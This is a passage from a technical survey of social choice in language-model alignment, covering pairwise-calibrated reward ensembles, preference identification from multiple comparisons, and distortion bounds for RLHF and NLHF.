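| Colour | Proportionality | 0.088 | 0.024 | 0.018 | 0.0003 | 0.0000 |
| Expertise | Win rate | 76% | 76% | 76% | 76% | 77% |
| Expertise | Proportionality | 0.143 | 0.142 | 0.139 | 0.127 | 0.132 |
| Style | Win rate | 84% | 84% | 84% | 85% | 85% |
| Style | Proportionality | 0.501 | 0.420 | 0.364 | 0.364 | 0.379 |

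Proportionality was highest at β = 0 in all three tasks, and higher than under DPO, but the trained models still fell far short of the theory. With ten colours, giving each one equally often would guarantee a ratio of at least 0.1, and the exact proportional policy would guarantee 0.2. The trained model reached only 0.088. The other two tasks have only two kinds of answer, so a ratio of 1 is possible. The high win rates suggest that the minority's preferred kind falls short. If so, the model gave it about 3% of the time in the expertise task and 10% in the style task, instead of 20%.

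The effect of β in the colour task is also hard to explain. The measured proportionality fell by almost three quarters when β rose from 0 to 0.0001. Since every limit lies between 0 and 1, the formula predicts that this increase should change the ratio of any two probabilities by at most 0.01%. The drop must therefore come from something in the training, so the results are weak evidence that developers can use β to control a real language model. One possible reason for the low ratios is the KL penalty, which Kim and colleagues added to both phases and which pulls the model towards its original, possibly lopsided, preferences.

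### Asking each person for more

Developers can easily distinguish the two evenly split populations by asking each person to compare y1 with both y2 and y3, then counting how many choose y1 both times. Half do so in the first population and nobody does in the second. Asking people to pick the best of all three would also reveal their first choices. For M responses, confirming that a particular response is someone's first choice takes M − 1 comparisons, which is impractical for a language model unless preferences have some structure.

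In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) assume such a structure. Each response has known numerical features, and each person has a weight for every feature. A person's utility for a response is the weighted sum of its features, and everyone's weights, treated as a vector, have the same length. The paper also assumes that developers can find a pair of responses that differ in any desired combination of features, changing the prompt if necessary.

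Under these assumptions, one comparison per person is enough to find the population's average weights. The difference in features between the response a person prefers and the one they reject points, on average, in the direction of that person's weights. Averaging these differences over people therefore recovers the average weights, which determine the response with the highest average utility. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* finds that anonymous comparisons cannot reveal average reward in general. The two results are consistent because the assumption of equal-length weights rules out a group that cares much more than everyone else.

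However, one comparison per person cannot show how much people differ. Suppose half of one population wants formal answers, half wants informal ones, and hardly anyone cares about length. In another population, half want long answers, half want short ones, and hardly anyone cares about formality. Almost any single comparison would split both populations evenly.

Developers can tell the two populations apart by asking each person to make two comparisons. The first is between a long, formal answer and a short, informal one, and the second is between a short, formal answer and a long, informal one. In the first population, each person chooses the formal answer both times or the informal answer both times. In the second population, people choose by length, so each person picks one formal and one informal answer.

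Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person identify the entire distribution of weights. Their proof recovers the distribution's moments, which are the population averages of products of weights. Answers to single questions determine all the moments with an odd number of factors. When the number of factors is even, the product splits into two parts with an odd number of factors each, and each person's pair of answers gives information about both parts at once. The result also holds for people who answer with Bradley–Terry noise.

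A single question can also be enough if people report whether their preference is strong. Ge and colleagues show that this identifies the whole distribution for almost any threshold that separates strong preferences from weak ones. Many preference datasets already record whether a preference is strong, but the proof requires tighter control over how much the two responses differ, and everyone must use the same threshold. Halpern and colleagues suggest that the time people take to choose might also provide information without extra questions, since it can indicate how strong a preference is.

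*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes that people's utilities follow a multivariate normal distribution. This distribution has an average for each response and a covariance for each pair, which measures whether people who like one response tend to like the other. The paper proves that pairwise comparisons are always consistent with infinitely many such distributions, but that best-of-three choices identify the averages and covariances, apart from a shift and scale that never affect choices.

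Paraphrases show why a third option helps. Suppose three responses have the same average utility, and y1 and y2 are paraphrases that each person values almost equally. People split evenly on every pair, just as they would for three unrelated responses with equal average utility and spread. But when people choose the best of all three, about half choose y3 and a quarter choose each paraphrase, whereas three unrelated responses would get a third each.

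The number of three-way observations the method needs grows roughly with the square of the number of responses, and Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that no method can do much better. Their bound also includes a factor of γ⁻²⁴, where γ is the probability of the rarest ordering of any three responses. Even at the largest possible γ, 1/6, this factor is about 5 × 10¹⁸, so the bound is of little use for estimating how much data a developer would need.

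In experiments, models used a person's ranking of four items to predict that person's preference between two others. On simulated data with strong correlations and equal averages, a model trained on best-of-three choices was right 79% of the time, while one trained on pairs did no better than chance. The gains on real data were much smaller. For ten kinds of sushi, accuracy was 68% with best-of-three choices, 65% with pairs, and 66% for a standard model with one score per item and no correlations. On film ratings from Netflix and MovieLens, the best-of-three model was within about one percentage point of the standard model.

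Correlations made more difference when choosing a menu of two kinds of sushi. The standard model picked tuna and fatty tuna, which have high average scores but appeal to mostly the same people. The best-of-three model replaced fatty tuna with sea urchin, which divides opinion and appeals more to people who don't like tuna. This menu included the favourite of more people in the test data.

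## Can a small set of reward functions represent the whole population?

A weighted mixture of rewards can reproduce a majority cycle that no single reward can, even if each reward in the mixture is consistent. The 40/30/30 population needs three rewards, one for each group's ranking, weighted 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Together they reproduce every pairwise share. Two rewards would not be enough, because the one with more weight would decide every majority.

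In their 2025 work on pairwise calibration, Halpern and colleagues turn this idea into a training method. They train a small set of reward models, called an ensemble, to match the share of annotators who prefer each response, without needing to know which annotator made which judgement. Developers can then train a separate policy on each reward model.

### Pairwise calibration

An ensemble consists of k rewards, r₁ to rₖ, with weights α₁ to αₖ that add up to 1. Its prediction for a pair of responses is the total weight of the rewards that score y above y′:

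p̂(y, y′) = Σ αⱼ · 1[rⱼ(y) > rⱼ(y′)],

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if the squared difference between p̂(y, y′) and P(y ≻ y′) is at most ε on average. The average covers many prompts and the pairs of responses that the base model generates for them. An ε of 0.01 corresponds to a typical (root-mean-square) error of 10 percentage points.

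This definition uses only the order of the scores, although a trained policy also depends on their size. Suppose 70% of the weight is on rewards that score y1 one point above y2, and 30% is on rewards that score it one point below. If these are the only responses and the reference policy gives them equal probability, policies trained at τ = 1 give y1 59% of the time on average. At τ = 0.1, they give it almost exactly 70% of the time. Halpern and colleagues ignore the size of the scores because this makes the analysis tractable and becomes accurate as τ approaches zero.

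Comparisons do not determine the population's rankings, so the goal is to find any calibrated ensemble of reward functions, not the true one. One of the resulting policies may therefore always give a response that nobody ranks first.

### Why an exact ensemble is hard to find

An ensemble with one reward per person would be perfectly calibrated, but developers never observe anyone's complete reward function, and training millions of models would be impractical. Far fewer rewards are enough for a single prompt.

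To see why, we can write each ranking of three responses as a point with three coordinates, one each for "y1 over y2", "y2 over y3" and "y1 over y3". A coordinate is 1 if the ranking agrees with the statement and 0 otherwise. The ranking y1, y2, y3 becomes (1, 1, 1), while y2, y3, y1 becomes (0, 1, 0) and y3, y1, y2 becomes (1, 0, 0). Six of the unit cube's eight corners are rankings, and the other two, (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), are cycles. The 40/30/30 population is the point (0.7, 0.7, 0.4), the weighted average of its three rankings.

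The set of all such averages is called the linear ordering polytope. Constantin Carathéodory showed in 1911 that any point in a d-dimensional polytope is an average of at most d + 1 corners. The linear ordering polytope has one dimension for each pair of responses, so four reward functions are always enough for three responses, and 46 for ten.

These reward functions exist, but finding them can be computationally hard. Halpern and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a perfectly calibrated ensemble, even for one prompt when the pairwise shares are known exactly.

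1. Suppose that a fast algorithm exists. Running it on any set of pairwise shares and checking the result would reveal whether some population could produce those shares. This amounts to testing whether a point lies in the polytope.
2. A standard result in optimisation converts a fast test of this kind into a fast way to minimise any linear function over the polytope.
3. One such function counts backward arrows. Given items connected by arrows, the minimum feedback arc set problem asks for an ordering in which as few arrows as possible point backwards. That number is a linear function of the ranking's coordinates, so its minimum over the polytope occurs at a ranking.
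4. This problem is NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for perfect calibration would imply P = NP.

The theorem concerns exact calibration in the worst case as the number of responses grows. It does not rule out fast methods for approximate calibration.

### How many rewards are enough?

Halpern and colleagues prove that some ensemble of about 1/(4ε) equally weighted rewards is always ε-pairwise calibrated. They consider an ensemble made up of the reward functions of k people drawn at random. If a share p of the population prefers y to y′, the share of the sample that does so is p on average, with variance p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). The squared error, averaged over samples, prompts and pairs, is therefore also at most 1/(4k), and at least one possible sample must have an error no larger than this average.

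The number of rewards needed for a given accuracy does not depend on the number of people, prompts or responses. A typical error of 10 percentage points takes 25 rewards, and halving the error takes four times as many. With eight rewards, the ensemble size used in the experiments, the typical error is guaranteed to be at most about 18 points.

An ensemble can be well calibrated on average and still leave out a minority. If it represents everyone except a group that makes up 10% of the population, its prediction for any pair is wrong by at most 10 percentage points, so ε is at most 0.01. A random sample of 25 people contains nobody from a 2% minority about 60% of the time.

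### Removing extreme rewards

Developers may want to leave out some views deliberately, because a calibrated ensemble could include a reward that most people would find objectionable. Halpern and colleagues give each reward a disagreement score, which is the probability that it orders a random pair differently from a random person. Let Φ be the lowest score that any reward can achieve. For any β of at least 2, they define an outlier as a reward with a score above

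βΦ + (β + 1)√ε.

Outliers provably have a total weight of at most 1/(β − 1) in an ε-calibrated ensemble. Developers can remove them without knowing the true pairwise shares, by discarding the rewards that disagree most with the rest of the ensemble. The typical error is then at most √ε + 1/(β − 1).

Suppose people nearly always agree, so that Φ is 0.05, and the ensemble has a typical error of one percentage point. With β = 5, a reward is an outlier if its score is above 0.31. Outliers have at most a quarter of the weight, and removing them raises the typical error to at most 26 percentage points.

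The theorem is much weaker when people disagree often. In MultiPref, a dataset of human judgements of chatbot answers, the majority view has 63% support on average, so every reward differs from annotators' judgements at least 37% of the time. With β = 3, the threshold is above 1, so no reward can be an outlier. With a smaller β, the theorem allows outliers to hold more than half the weight.

The disagreement score also measures how unpopular a reward function is, not how harmful it is. A reward function that matches the majority's preferences on 99% of prompts but favours dangerous answers on the rest would have a low score, while one that represents a harmless but unusual taste could have a high score.

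### Learning from a few judgements per pair

Datasets contain only a few judgements of each pair, so the observed shares are noisy. If four annotators judge a pair that splits the population 70 to 30, the observed share has an average squared error of 0.7 × 0.3/4, or about 0.05. Even a perfectly calibrated ensemble would appear to have this error. But the noise adds the same amount to every ensemble's expected error, so minimising the measured error is still sound.

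Halpern and colleagues also bound how far an ensemble's measured error can differ from its expected error. The number of comparisons this requires grows roughly in proportion to the number of rewards and to the VC dimension of the reward models, a standard measure of how flexibly the models can fit data. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) proves a similar bound for a single set of collective decisions based on a sample of people's opinions.

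These bounds show that learning is possible, but they are too loose for planning a dataset. For eight linear rewards that each use 4,096 features of the text, Halpern and colleagues' bound requires about 12 billion comparisons to guarantee a gap of at most 0.1. The largest dataset in their experiments has 263,256 comparisons.

### Training one reward at a time

Optimising all the rewards and weights together would take too much computation, so Halpern and colleagues add one reward at a time:

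1. Train a reward model so that σ(r(y) − r(y′)) is as close as possible to the observed share of annotators who prefer y, measured by squared error.
2. For each pair, subtract the ensemble's prediction from the observed share. The result is called the residual.
3. Train another reward model from the same starting point, using the residuals as its targets.
4. Choose new weights for all the rewards to minimise the squared error, then return to step 2.

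The pairs that the ensemble predicts worst have the largest residuals, so they influence the next reward most. Training stops after a fixed number of rewards or when the error on separate validation data no longer falls.

This procedure does not always find the best ensemble. Suppose the scores for the 40/30/30 population can vary freely, and each pair appears equally often in both orders. The procedure first produces a reward that ranks y1, y2, y3, then one that ranks y3, y2, y1. The best weights for these two are 0.6 and 0.4, which give a typical error of 14 percentage points. But this ensemble predicts that 60% prefer y1 to y3, when only 40% do, so it does not reproduce the cycle. The next reward also ranks y3, y2, y1, so training stops improving the ensemble, even though three rewards could represent the population exactly. In practice, random variation between training runs might allow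 further progress.

### What the experiments found

Halpern and colleagues trained an ensemble of eight reward functions on each of four datasets, starting from Meta's Llama-3-8B. They compared each ensemble with an ideal deterministic reward function that agrees with the majority on every pair. If a share p of annotators forms the majority on a pair, the ideal function's squared error is (1 − p)². The average majority share in each dataset determines the range in which the ideal function's mean error must lie. The last column shows how much higher or lower the error would be for an ensemble that predicts an even split on every pair.

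| Dataset | Pairs | Judgements per pair | Average majority | Error of ideal single reward | Even split compared with ideal reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4.0 | 63% | 0.14–0.19 | 0.12 lower |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 | 76% | 0.06–0.12 | 0.01 higher |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% | 0.07–0.13 | 0.01 lower |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.6 | 84% | 0.03–0.08 | 0.09 higher |

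On all four datasets, two to four rewards were enough to beat the ideal single reward on prompts outside the training data. The improvement levelled off at about six rewards. The judgements in one dataset, PersonalLLM, come from other reward models, while those in the other three come from people.

An ensemble can beat this benchmark without learning anything about the responses. Any reward combined with its exact opposite, at equal weights, predicts an even split on every pair. The error of this ensemble minus that of the ideal deterministic reward is exactly the average majority minus 0.75, so the ensemble wins whenever the average majority is below 0.75. It would therefore beat the benchmark on MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Reddit TL;DR, a dataset of summaries, is the only dataset where beating the benchmark clearly requires learning which responses people prefer.

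The benchmark also leaves out the probabilities that a single Bradley–Terry reward predicts. In the 40/30/30 population, the mean squared error is 0.18 for the best deterministic reward and 0.03 for the Bradley–Terry fit. Comparing only the order of scores makes sense if developers train policies with a very small τ, but it overstates how badly a single reward predicts people's judgements.

To test whether the rewards differed, Halpern and colleagues used each one to rank 100 responses to each of 50 prompts. They measured the correlation between rankings, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlations ranged from −0.33 to 0.69 on MultiPref and from 0.22 to 0.50 on Reddit TL;DR. The rewards therefore differ, but they may not each represent a coherent point of view, because poorly trained rewards that ranked responses almost at random would also have low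 correlations.

The responses that scored highest under each reward function differed mainly in tone and emphasis. For a prompt asking whether the Bible is based on facts, the top responses under five reward functions were all cautious and neutral but varied in length. For a prompt asking which sport is hardest, two of the five reward functions gave the same response the highest score. One language model generated all the responses, and the reward functions only served to select among them, so the experiment did not test separately trained policies.

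### Other distributions over rewards

An earlier approach, introduced in *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023), gives each response a distribution of scores instead of a single score. It addresses hidden context, which is anything that affects people's judgements but is not available to the reward model. For example, some annotators may judge how helpful an answer is while others judge how harmful it is. An answer that complies with a dangerous request then gets high scores from the first group and low scores from the second. Developers can detect this conflict from the wide distribution of scores, and can train the policy to avoid responses with a substantial chance of a low score. In experiments with chatbots, this made the models significantly less vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training.

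Separate distributions for each response do not show which scores belong to the same person. In the 40/30/30 population, y1 scores 2 with 40% of people, 1 with 30% and 0 with 30%. If we draw each response's score independently and split ties evenly, y1 beats y2 54% of the time, y2 beats y3 54% of the time, and y3 beats y1 only 44% of the time. The true shares are 70%, 70% and 60%, which form a cycle that the independent draws lose. An ensemble preserves the cycle because each of its reward functions scores all the responses together.

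*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) divides distributional reward models into three types: those that learn an average and a variance for each response, those that learn probabilities for a set of score categories, and ensembles. For the first type, comparisons alone do not determine the distributions. If scores follow normal distributions, for example, doubling every average and standard deviation leaves all the predicted shares unchanged. The paper's proposed solution is to add two coarse quality labels as reference points.

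*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) uses a more flexible method that can learn distributions with several peaks. In tests on HelpSteer2 examples with repeated human ratings, the learned distributions had several peaks more often when raters disagreed more. This is more direct evidence about human disagreement than low correlations between rewards, because the test compares the model's output with repeated ratings of the same response.

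Differences in ratings do not always reflect differences in values. *PEBS* (2026) points out that some annotators use only part of a 100-point scale while others spread their ratings widely, and that pooling these ratings can produce a reward that fits nobody. Pairwise calibration avoids this problem when the same person rates both responses, because stretching a scale does not change which response gets the higher rating.

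*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) instead treats the spread of an ensemble's scores as a measure of the reward model's own uncertainty. More data should reduce that uncertainty, but it would not reduce disagreement between people.

If developers need only the pairwise shares, meaning the proportion of people who would prefer each of two responses, one model may be enough. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trains a single AI judge to predict these shares. One version learns from 5,000 prompts with ten labels each, and another from 50,000 prompts with one label each. The labels come from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rather than from people. Such a judge does not supply the separate, consistent rewards needed to train several policies.

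### Three ways to use an ensemble

Halpern and colleagues describe three ways to answer users with a set of policies.

**Show several answers.** The system gets a response from every policy and either lists them side by side or combines them into one consensus statement. They suggest this for open-ended advice, policy discussions and brainstorming. It takes more compute because every request runs every policy. A simple list also leaves out the weights, so a view held by 2% of people appears next to one held by 49%. A consensus statement is a new response, and calibration does not guarantee how people would rank it against the originals.

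The system can **let the user choose** by applying the policy that best matches a preference the user has stated. This requires a description of each policy, which the training procedure does not provide. A reward trained to correct the ensemble's remaining errors may not correspond to any recognisable outlook.

An alternative is to ask users to compare a few examples. In *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) find the main directions in which people's choices vary and treat each direction, and its opposite, as a reward. A new user then makes some comparisons, and the rewards that best predict those choices get more weight. The method doesn't require knowing who made the original comparisons, but Kalra and colleagues tested it on simulated control tasks, such as driving, not on language models.

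*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes learning a separate reward for each person. Halpern and colleagues prefer a small ensemble, partly because they worry that extreme personalisation would reinforce people's biases and create echo chambers.

For each request, the system draws one policy at random according to the weights and returns its response. Over many requests, each policy answers in proportion to its weight. This avoids the preference collapse that occurs when one reward determines every answer. Halpern and colleagues recommend it especially for creative work, such as writing stories or generating images, where variety is valuable in itself.

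A single model could instead adopt different perspectives when instructed, so several policies would not be needed. Halpern and colleagues object that models often give inconsistent or stereotyped answers when told to represent a particular group. The evidence they cite dates from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may do better.

### Should a lottery decide the answer?

Sampling treats groups fairly over many requests, but each user gets one view, chosen at random. In the 40/30/30 population, a user receives their first choice only 34% of the time (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3²), while a model that always gave y1 would satisfy 40% of users. With sampling, however, people who favour y3 get it in 30% of their requests instead of never.

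Someone who asks only once for advice about a family quarrel may not benefit, because they might be told to see a counsellor without learning that most people prefer some other answer. If they ask again, there is a 66% chance that a different policy will respond, so the advice may seem inconsistent. Permanently assigning each user one policy would prevent this inconsistency, but 66% of users would get a policy whose answer is not their first choice.

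The main reply to this objection is to use sampling only where variety is the goal. *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models* (Shapira, Xiong and Singh) suggests sampling policies to reflect variation in the population, or presenting several good responses when people legitimately disagree. For advice, showing several answers meets the objection better than sampling does, because users can see that opinions differ and choose for themselves.

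Questions of fact and safety need a different rule. If 30% of annotators prefer a false medical claim, a calibrated ensemble gives 30% of its weight to rewards that favour the claim, and sampling from the ensemble would then repeat it to some users. Xiao and colleagues restrict preference matching to matters of opinion and taste for the same reason. Questions of fact and safety cannot be identified from the pairwise shares, since a 70/30 split over a joke looks the same as one over a drug dose. Removing outliers would not solve this either, because a reward's disagreement score is averaged over all prompts.

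Halpern and colleagues accept that pairwise calibration may be inappropriate for highly contested or sensitive issues, where a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer. They add that refusing too often makes a model less useful, and that apparently neutral answers can be biased in how they frame an issue.

For safety, distributional preference learning can be used to avoid answers that some annotators would score low, rather than to reproduce their disagreement. Suppose 70% of annotators consider an answer helpful and 30% consider it dangerous. Sampling from a calibrated ensemble could give that answer 70% of the time, while a policy trained to avoid low scores could reject it every time. Such a policy gives a minority something close to a veto, which may be appropriate for dangerous instructions but would make a model bland if it applied to humour or fiction.

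Halpern and colleagues tested how well the rewards matched recorded judgements but did not run a user study. Their results therefore provide no evidence about whether people would rather see several answers, choose a policy or accept a random draw.

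## How much user welfare can a lottery guarantee?

A policy can exactly match the share of people who prefer each response and still give people much less of what they value than another policy would, because those shares don't measure how much people care. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) prove that the lottery from Nash learning (NLHF) has the best worst-case guarantee against this loss that is possible with one comparison per person. If people choose their best response over their worst 99% of the time, the lottery delivers at least 43% of the highest achievable average utility. The guarantee for RLHF is weaker, and it can disappear when developers compare some pairs far more often than others.

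### Why preference shares hide intensity

Gölz and colleagues assume that each person gives every response y a utility u(y) between 0 and 1, and chooses y over y′ with probability

σ(η(u(y) − u(y′))).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula applied to each person separately. The sharpness η (β in the paper) measures how reliably people choose the response they value more. The examples below all use η = 4.6, which means that a person picks a response worth 1 over one worth 0 in 99% of comparisons.

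In one population, a third of people value y1 at 1 and y2 at 0, and choose y1 99% of the time. The other two thirds value y1 at 0 and y2 at 0.233, and choose y1 25.5% of the time. P(y1 ≻ y2) is therefore 1/3 × 0.99 + 2/3 × 0.255 = 0.5. A second population is identical except that y1 and y2 swap places, so P(y1 ≻ y2) is also 0.5. But the average utility of y1 is 0.33 in the first population and 0.16 in the second, and the reverse for y2. With one comparison per person, no amount of data can show which response has the higher average utility.

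This happens because the logistic curve flattens as the gap in utility grows. The larger group's gap is less than a quarter of the smaller group's, but it moves each person's choice probabilities half as far from an even split as the smaller group's gap does. If choice probabilities rose linearly with the gap, P(y1 ≻ y2) − 1/2 would be proportional to the difference in average utility, and comparisons would reveal the response with the higher average utility. Halpern and colleagues note in their 2026 survey that every non-linear link function has this problem, even with only two responses.

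Randomising reduces the worst-case loss. A model that always gives y1 achieves the best possible average in the first population but only 47% of it in the second, whereas a model that chooses by coin toss achieves 73% in both.

### The bounds without a KL penalty

The distortion of a method is the worst-case ratio, over all possible populations, of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility of the method's policy. Gölz and colleagues let the number of comparisons grow without limit, so distortion measures what the method loses even with unlimited data. A distortion of 1 means the method always finds the best policy, and a distortion of 2 means it always delivers at least half of the highest achievable average utility.

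For NLHF, the distortion is

D(η) = η / (4σ(η) − 2),

which is close to η/2 when η is large. No method that sees one comparison per person can guarantee less when there are many responses. RLHF's distortion is at least about η for large η, and Gölz and colleagues prove that it is at most D(η)², which is of order η². *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) lowers this upper bound to 2D(η) for people whose rankings each follow a Luce model based on their own utilities. RLHF's worst case is therefore about twice as bad as NLHF's when η is large.

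| η | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | NLHF | RLHF, at least | RLHF, at most (2025) | RLHF, at most (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.17 | 2.16 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.34 | 3.15 | 5.50 | 4.69 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 8.03 | 25.0 | 10.0 |

The newer bound improves on the older one only when η is above about 3.8. DPO produces the same policy as RLHF in this setting, so the same bounds apply to DPO.

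More reliable choices make every method's guarantee worse, because less noise means less information about how strongly people feel.

### Why no method can do better

The lower bound extends the example of the two populations. Suppose there are 100 responses, one of which is special. A third of people value the special response at 1 and the rest at 0. The other two thirds value the special response at 0 and each of the rest at 0.233. Every pair of responses then splits people evenly, no matter which response is special.

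Any policy must give at least one response a probability of 1% or less, and that response might be the special one. The policy's average utility is then at most 0.157. Always giving the special response would yield 0.333, a ratio of 2.1. If the larger group grows while its utilities shrink, so that every pair still splits evenly, the ratio approaches D(η), or 2.34, as the number of responses increases.

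If each person makes two or more comparisons, a method might find the special response by comparing one person's answers with each other. But Gölz and colleagues show that the bound still holds for any rule that picks a Condorcet loser (a response that loses to every other by majority) with probability at most 1/m, where m is the number of responses. RLHF and NLHF both meet this condition when there is no KL penalty.

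### Why NLHF reaches the bound

The proof relies only on the fact that no policy beats NLHF's policy by majority. Let U be average utility and c = σ(η) − 1/2.

1. Take a person who values y at u and y′ at v. If u is larger, the logistic curve lies below its tangent at zero, so σ(η(u − v)) − 1/2 is at most (η/4)(u − v). If v is larger, the curve lies below a straight line of slope c, so the same quantity is at most c(u − v). Since η/4 is at least c, it is at most (η/4)u − cv in both cases.
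2. Averaging over people gives P(y ≻ y′) − 1/2 ≤ (η/4)U(y) − cU(y′). Averaging over responses gives the same inequality for policies.
3. Let π be NLHF's policy and π* the policy with the highest average utility. Since π wins at least half the time against π*, 0 ≤ (η/4)U(π) − cU(π*).
4. Therefore U(π*)/U(π) is at most η/(4c), which equals D(η).

RLHF's policy has no such guarantee against π*, because Borda scores measure performance only against the responses that developers sampled. The proof for RLHF must therefore compare both the Borda winner and the best response with the sampled responses, so it uses the inequality twice, which produces the square.

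### When the Borda choice does worse, and when it does better

In the following population, RLHF can choose the worst of three responses:

- 25% of people value y1, y2 and y3 at 0.6, 1 and 0;
- 20% value them at 1, 0 and 0.2;
- 55% value them at 0, 0 and 0.2.

The table gives the resulting pairwise shares. The Borda scores are for a case where y2 makes up 80% of the responses that developers sample for comparison and the other two make up 10% each.

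| | y1 | y2 | y3 | Borda score | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | – | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| y2 | 0.49 | – | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| y3 | 0.41 | 0.54 | – | 0.52 | 0.15 |

NLHF always gives y1, the Condorcet winner, which also has the highest average utility. RLHF gives y3 because y3 does slightly better than y1 against the most common opponent, even though y3's average utility is less than half of y1's. If developers sampled all three responses equally often, RLHF would also give y1.

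NLHF has a better worst case than RLHF, but RLHF does better in some populations. For example, suppose 30% of people value y1, y2 and y3 at 1, 0.5 and 0, while 70% value them at 0, 0 and 0.2. Then y3 narrowly beats both others, so NLHF always chooses it, for an average utility of 0.14. With equal sampling, y1 has the highest Borda score, so RLHF chooses it and achieves 0.30. Borda does better here because y1's large lead over y2 reflects the strong preferences of the 30%.

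### What a KL penalty changes

Gölz and colleagues model the KL penalty as a budget, a fixed limit on the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy. The benchmark is the best policy within the same budget. NLHF's distortion is still at most D(η) for any reference policy and any budget. The same proof applies because the rival in NLHF's game can choose any policy within the budget, including the best one.

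Developers usually set a penalty instead of a budget. A policy trained with a penalty is also optimal for a budget equal to its own divergence from the reference policy. NLHF with a penalty therefore achieves at least 1/D(η) of the average utility of any policy that diverges no further from the reference policy than the NLHF policy does. This benchmark becomes easier to meet as the penalty grows. If the penalty is so strong that the trained policy stays identical to the reference policy, the guarantee is trivial because it only compares the reference policy with itself.

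RLHF can do much worse under a budget. The problem arises when the responses in the comparison data differ from those that the reference policy tends to give. Consider this population:

- 96% of people value y1, y2 and y3 at 0.2, 0 and 1;
- 4% value them at 0, 1 and 0.

Developers mostly sample y3, but the reference policy gives it so rarely that training cannot make it common within the budget, so the choice is between y1 and y2. In a direct comparison, 69% prefer y1, and its average utility is 0.19, against 0.04 for y2. But most of the reward model's data on both comes from comparisons with y3, which y2 wins 4.9% of the time and y1 4.4%. If y3 makes up 98% of the sampled responses, y2 gets the higher reward. RLHF then gives y2 nearly all the time, while NLHF favours y1.

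The larger η is, the smaller the minority needed to produce this error. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion can therefore grow exponentially with η. They leave open what happens when the comparison data come from the reference policy.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, bounds the distortion of a version of RLHF that clips rewards to a limited range. When the comparison data and the reference policy have the same distribution of responses, the distortion is of order η, which is within a constant factor of the best possible. When the distributions differ, it is of order ηB in a representative range of penalty strengths, ignoring logarithmic factors. B bounds the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probabilities under the two distributions, so it is about 3 if no response is more than 20 times as common in one as in the other. The exponential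 loss therefore comes from an extreme mismatch between the distributions, not from disagreement alone. Developers who sample responses from the model they are about to train largely avoid such a mismatch, but those who reuse comparisons of other models' answers may not.

### When developers compare some pairs more often

The results above assume that developers draw the two responses in each pair independently. If they choose pairs in some other way, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit, whatever the value of η and even without a KL penalty.

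The proof builds a chain of responses in which each has lower average utility than the one before, although a majority prefers it. Three groups of equal size all value the first response at 0.33. The second response is worth nothing to the first group and 0.49 to each of the others. About 51% of people choose it over the first, but average utility falls from 0.333 to 0.326. The third response reduces the second group's utility from 0.49 to zero and raises that of each other group by 0.22, so the average falls to 0.308. Repeating this step brings average utility as close to zero as desired.

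If developers mostly compare neighbouring responses in the chain, the fitted rewards rise along the chain and a model trained with RLHF gives the last response. NLHF's bound still holds because its payoff depends on the share of users who prefer each response in a pair, not on how often developers compare that pair.

Gölz and colleagues point out that Chatbot Arena's leaderboard fits the same kind of scores to votes and oversamples new and highly ranked models. In theory, the top-ranked model could therefore give users far less average utility than another model on the list, though the paper does not show that this has happened.

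NLHF still needs enough data on every pair. Its guarantee has an error term that depends on how rarely developers sample the least common response. If two responses each make up 0.1% of the sample, a million comparisons will include that pair only about twice.

### What the average leaves out

A policy can achieve high average utility while ignoring a large minority. If 51% of users prefer one response and 49% prefer another, NLHF always gives the majority's choice. If everyone values their preferred response at 1 and the other at 0, the average utility is 0.51, the highest any single policy can achieve.

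Other measures of welfare also depend on how utilities are spread across people. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with a response worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but Nash welfare, which multiplies people's utilities together, is higher for the first. One comparison per person is not enough for such a measure, because it does not show how much people differ.

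*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* examines which participants or groups cause the loss in average utility, instead of measuring only the total loss. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the guarantee to groups. Their method, GLHF, uses what the system knows about users, such as their settings, to give different groups different lotteries. Developers list the groups in advance, and a person may belong to several.

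GLHF searches for a policy that no fixed lottery beats by much within any listed group. The four-step proof then applies to each group separately, so every group's distortion bound approaches D(η) as data accumulate. In the 51/49 population, a system with access to each user's group could give everyone their favourite response.

The data required grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but is inversely proportional to the smallest group's share of the population. The constants are also large. With ten responses, 20 groups and a million comparisons, a group that makes up 10% of the population could, under the formula, fall about 0.13 below its limiting guarantee on a scale from 0 to 1. This figure assumes no KL constraint, 95% confidence, and a sampling method that concentrates on responses the current policy is likely to give.

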